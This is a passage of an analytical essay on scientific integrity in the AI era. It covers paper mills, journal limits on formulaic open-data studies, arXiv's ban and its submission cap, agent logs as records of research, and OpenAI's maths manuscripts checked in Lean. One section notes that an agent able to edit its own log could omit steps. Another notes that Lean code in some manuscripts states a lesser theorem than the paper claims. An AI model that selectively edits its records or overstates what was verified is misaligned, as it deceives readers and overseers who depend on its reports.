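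The Stockholm Declaration asks hiring, promotion and grant committees to reward quality instead of quantity. A later paper, *The Stockholm Declaration advocates a broad approach for reformation of science publishing*, adds that nobody should rank academics or universities by measures such as citation counts. It also recommends phasing out public spending on commercial publishing and returning publishers' profits to science. Someone could support the changes to promotion but oppose the changes to publishing, so combining them may make agreement harder.

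Reform of this kind is slow and uneven. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, a January 2026 editorial in the journal *eNeuro*, sees no sign that career pressure, metrics and rankings are weakening, and concedes that a journal can't reform the system alone. Thousands of universities and ministries set their own rules, and mills can sell to people assessed by those that still count papers. Counting also appeals to committees because it takes minutes and is harder to bend in a friend's favour than an opinion about quality.

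United2Act, an initiative that coordinates action against paper mills, tries to reach the funders and universities that control these rewards. In its consensus statement of January 2024, it promised to study mills more closely and find better ways to verify authors' identities. "There've been too many empty words," its co-chair Deborah Kahn said then, according to Library Learning Space. STM's *United2Act Phase 1* describes the guidance, publications and training resources that five working groups have since produced. A two-year second phase will try to get people to use them. This may help universities recognise bought papers, but training doesn't remove a requirement to publish.

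### Limits on open-data papers

Journals have acted most firmly on formulaic studies of public health data. Enssib's *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* gives as examples a link between vitamin D and depression in men over 65 and one between poor dental health and diabetes in women aged 18 to 45. Each different combination of age and sex makes another paper possible.

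PLOS and Frontiers announced their restrictions in September 2025. NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* reports that two major publishers now automatically reject the vast majority of papers based on such data. McDonald's *When it comes to open health data, how open is too open?* summarises a *Science* report that journals have turned away thousands of submissions. That is a measurable effect on those journals, but some of the rejected papers may have appeared elsewhere. The count by Spick's team can't show whether they did, because it ends with 2025, and most of that year came before the restrictions.

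Rumi Chunara, an associate professor at New York University who sometimes uses public data, thinks the policies are reasonable. According to NYU, she finds checklists like the *Journal of Global Health*'s slow to complete but good for research quality.

The US government publishes the NHANES health survey and has told editors what to look for in papers that use it. CDC (2026) warns about skip patterns, which are questions that some participants never get because of an earlier answer. For example, a survey might ask only smokers how many cigarettes they smoke a day. An author who divides the total by everyone in the survey gets the wrong average. Laboratory equipment has also changed over the years. The agency compared the old and new equipment and, where the results differed, published equations to adjust for the difference. An author who ignores these equations could mistake the effect of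 new equipment for a change in the nation's health. An editor can check both points against the survey's documentation, but an AI agent that reads the documentation can get them right and still produce a worthless paper.

### ArXiv's ban and its monthly limit

In May 2026 arXiv clarified its penalty for unchecked AI output, in an announcement by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. The penalty applies to papers with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model wrote, which means "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). The authors are banned for one year, and after that arXiv will accept their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

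Such evidence includes fabricated references and leftover chatbot remarks. Research Information quotes one such remark, an offer to make changes to a 200-word summary. TechSpot reports that moderators have to verify the evidence before imposing a ban and that authors can appeal.

Sigurðsson's account in CERN Courier is somewhat milder. Suspended authors can ask to return after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three submissions. All co-authors who agreed to be on the paper share responsibility. ArXiv treats adding someone without their knowledge as serious misconduct and would generally refer the case to the institutions involved.

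An advantage of the ban is that arXiv doesn't have to prove intent, only that nobody checked the text. But anyone can remove this evidence by running a reference checker before submitting, and a paper mill has more reason to do so than a hurried student does.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. A rough calculation supports their doubt. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with a few missing references had risen by 3.6 percentage points by August 2025. At arXiv's September 2026 volume, 3.6% of papers would be about 1,450 a month for moderators to verify, though better models may have reduced the number since. ArXiv doesn't seem to have published a count of its suspensions, so the effect of the ban is unknown.

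More is known about a second rule, which limits how often people can submit. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that AI has cast doubt on the old practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been limited to two papers a month. arXiv calls this a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

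Submissions in October rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Allowing for October's extra day, the increase was only about 1%. The author cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data without a comparison can't show that it did.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. A mill's papers also reach arXiv under many customers' names, and few customers need more than two a month. The limit mostly affects individuals who produce a lot, and rejected papers count towards it too. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time of volunteer moderators, and that people who use AI or laboratory automation can now do real research much faster.

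### Few penalties for buyers and sellers

There is little evidence that buyers or sellers of papers face serious penalties. Hindawi banned the people it had linked to its review rings, but most of the known Pharmakon authors kept publishing. Retraction is a weak deterrent because it usually comes so late that the buyer may already have been promoted. A ban on authors, like arXiv's, leaves the seller free to find new customers. The Stockholm Declaration calls for national and international legislation that penalises both individuals and mills.

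### What an agent can record

The buyer of a fabricated experiment has no records from the months it supposedly took. A research agent works on a computer, which can store every search, every version of the code and every run, including failed ones. An honest user of an agent could hand over these records with very little effort.

Logs could expose selective reporting, which published data often can't. Suchak and colleagues could correct only for tests that had led to a paper, but a complete log would show how many other tests an agent had run.

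Whoever keeps a log can leave things out of it. A user can run an agent twenty times and submit only the log of the run that worked, and an agent that can edit its own log can omit steps. A company that rents out the computers could keep a separate record, which would be harder to alter but would miss any runs done elsewhere. Even a complete log shows only what the computer did, so an agent that analyses an invented spreadsheet will still produce an accurate log.

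A person also has to answer for the result. ArXiv holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. Suspending the agent instead would achieve nothing, because its user could start another copy. But one person can now put their name to more papers than they could read, and a log doesn't help unless someone reads it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not made public, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company disclosed estimates of the computing involved, on average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and the number of problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts that number at about 4,000, so the model made progress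 on roughly one in eleven.

Paper mills never disclose their failures, and few honest researchers do. OpenAI's maths release included only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which give much less detail than a log would. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work with the same model, and some researchers objected that it was closed. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

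About 45% of the 722 AI math manuscripts that OpenAI released came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company warned that results without Lean code might contain errors. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

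A day is much faster than the years a journal usually takes. A mathematician can find a wrong sign by reading the proof, without asking for records or repeating an experiment, and OpenAI had no reason to defend its mistake for long. The three withdrawals are less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, but that is a minimum, since one day was not enough to read them all.

### Why a proof can be settled and an experiment cannot

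*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. The computer checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, from the definitions or from results already proved, many of them in a large shared library called Mathlib. If a sign error breaks the argument, some step doesn't follow and Lean rejects the proof. The reader doesn't have to trust the author or even understand the proof.

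The reader still has to understand what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but would reject any attempted proof.

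The main thing to look for is therefore a correct proof of the wrong statement. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of those papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. A reader who sees only that a paper "has Lean code" could easily be misled, much as a working link can lead to a source that doesn't support the claim.

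A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the statements easily, but not always. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory checking it. The check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checks, and might have others. Xena nevertheless sees no reason to expect that OpenAI's proofs will fail such tests, many of which nobody has run yet.

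All these problems concern the statement, the code or the checking program, which other people can examine. A laboratory result also depends on an experiment carried out once in a particular place. If a paper reports that suppressing the molecule SNHG1 slowed the growth of cancer cells, a program can check that the averages follow from the measurements, but no program can determine from the data file whether anyone grew the cells.

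Lean also differs from the other checks in that it doesn't need to be expensive to pass, because a mill that passes it has proved the theorem. Taylor says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now use Lean to verify their own results. If a laboratory could produce convincing raw data that cheaply, the data would be worthless as evidence.

The theorem may still be trivial, and mills could sell true but pointless theorems as easily as pointless studies of survey data. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean experts also raise concerns about quality. They welcome AI's ability to write formal proofs, but think that a badly done rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

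Much of science is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a laboratory experiment. If an agent analyses NHANES data, anyone can download the same data from the government, rerun the code and see whether the numbers match. This shows whether the agent did the analysis, though not whether it was worth doing. The nearest equivalent for the SNHG1 experiment is for another laboratory to repeat it, as Cackowski and Zielske did.
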